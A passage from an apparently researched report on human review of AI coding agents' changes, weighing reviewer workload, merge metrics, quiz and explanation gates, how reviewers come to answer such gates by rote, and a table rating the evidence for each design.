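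The main drawback is how much of the senior engineer's time this takes. If five colleagues each submit 2,000 lines a week, reading them at 200 to 400 lines an hour takes 25 to 50 hours. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that waiting for the code's owner to review each change stops working when one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning. Anthropic suggests that teams let engineers approve routine plans themselves and send only higher-risk ones to a technical lead or architect.

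Anthropic also proposes measuring how many changes merge after the first attempt, how much rework each one needs, and how often the merged diff matches the plan. These numbers are easy to collect, but they can be misread. More changes will merge at the first attempt if reviewers stop objecting. The match with the plan will also mislead if engineers follow Anthropic's advice to update the plan whenever the code departs from it, because the two will then always agree. Comparing the code with the plan the engineer first approved would avoid this problem.

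### How added friction becomes routine

Developers can come to answer quizzes and write explanations as automatically as they approve permission prompts, because careless answers rarely cause trouble. Standard questions also encourage stock answers. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 62% of the explanations that the grading model rejected just repeated the AI's prompt or the names in the code. Participants used the gate for only one session, though, and over months they might learn which phrases pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point, that forcing functions could improve average results in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text.

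Deadlines make this more likely. If reviewers have to answer extra questions in the same number of hours, they have less time to think about the riskiest changes. Required exercises may also replace checks that people would have chosen to do. In the trial with 82 students, those who only saw the code ran it an average of 3.9 times afterwards, compared with 0.6 times for those who had predicted its variables. The second group had already watched the code run during the exercise, so they may have lost little by running it less. A developer who has just passed a quiz might similarly feel that the checking is done, even if no question covered the search page.

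Asking less often, and only about risky changes, should slow this down. Questions also need to be specific to the change, so that developers can't pass by repeating an earlier answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and reduce performance. No trial described here lasted long enough to show whether people keep thinking about the questions after the first few weeks.

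| Design | Main target | Strength of evidence for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Check-ins that adapt to the developer | Safety and correctness | Very weak: one run per condition, with simulated developers |
| Check-ins partway through a task | Correctness | Indirect: saved time for 48 people, but not in coding |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Correctness | Indirect: forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions about meals |
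| Predicting code | Understanding | Weak: no reliable gain in two student trials |
| Explaining code before using it | Understanding | Moderate for novices: large effect in one trial, on a fault close to the gate's question |
| Quizzes before merging | Understanding | None beyond developers' own accounts |
| Modes that leave code to write | Understanding | Very weak: users' comments on similar tools |
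| Smaller changes | Correctness | Indirect: a 2006 study of human-written code |
| Sorting by risk | Safety and correctness | Very weak: part of the Hedwig simulation |
| Named owner | Understanding | Weak: reviewers report the problem, but nobody has tested the rule |
| Senior approval | Safety and correctness | None: conflicting reports about one company |
| Comparing merged code with the plan | Correctness | None: a recommendation without reported results |
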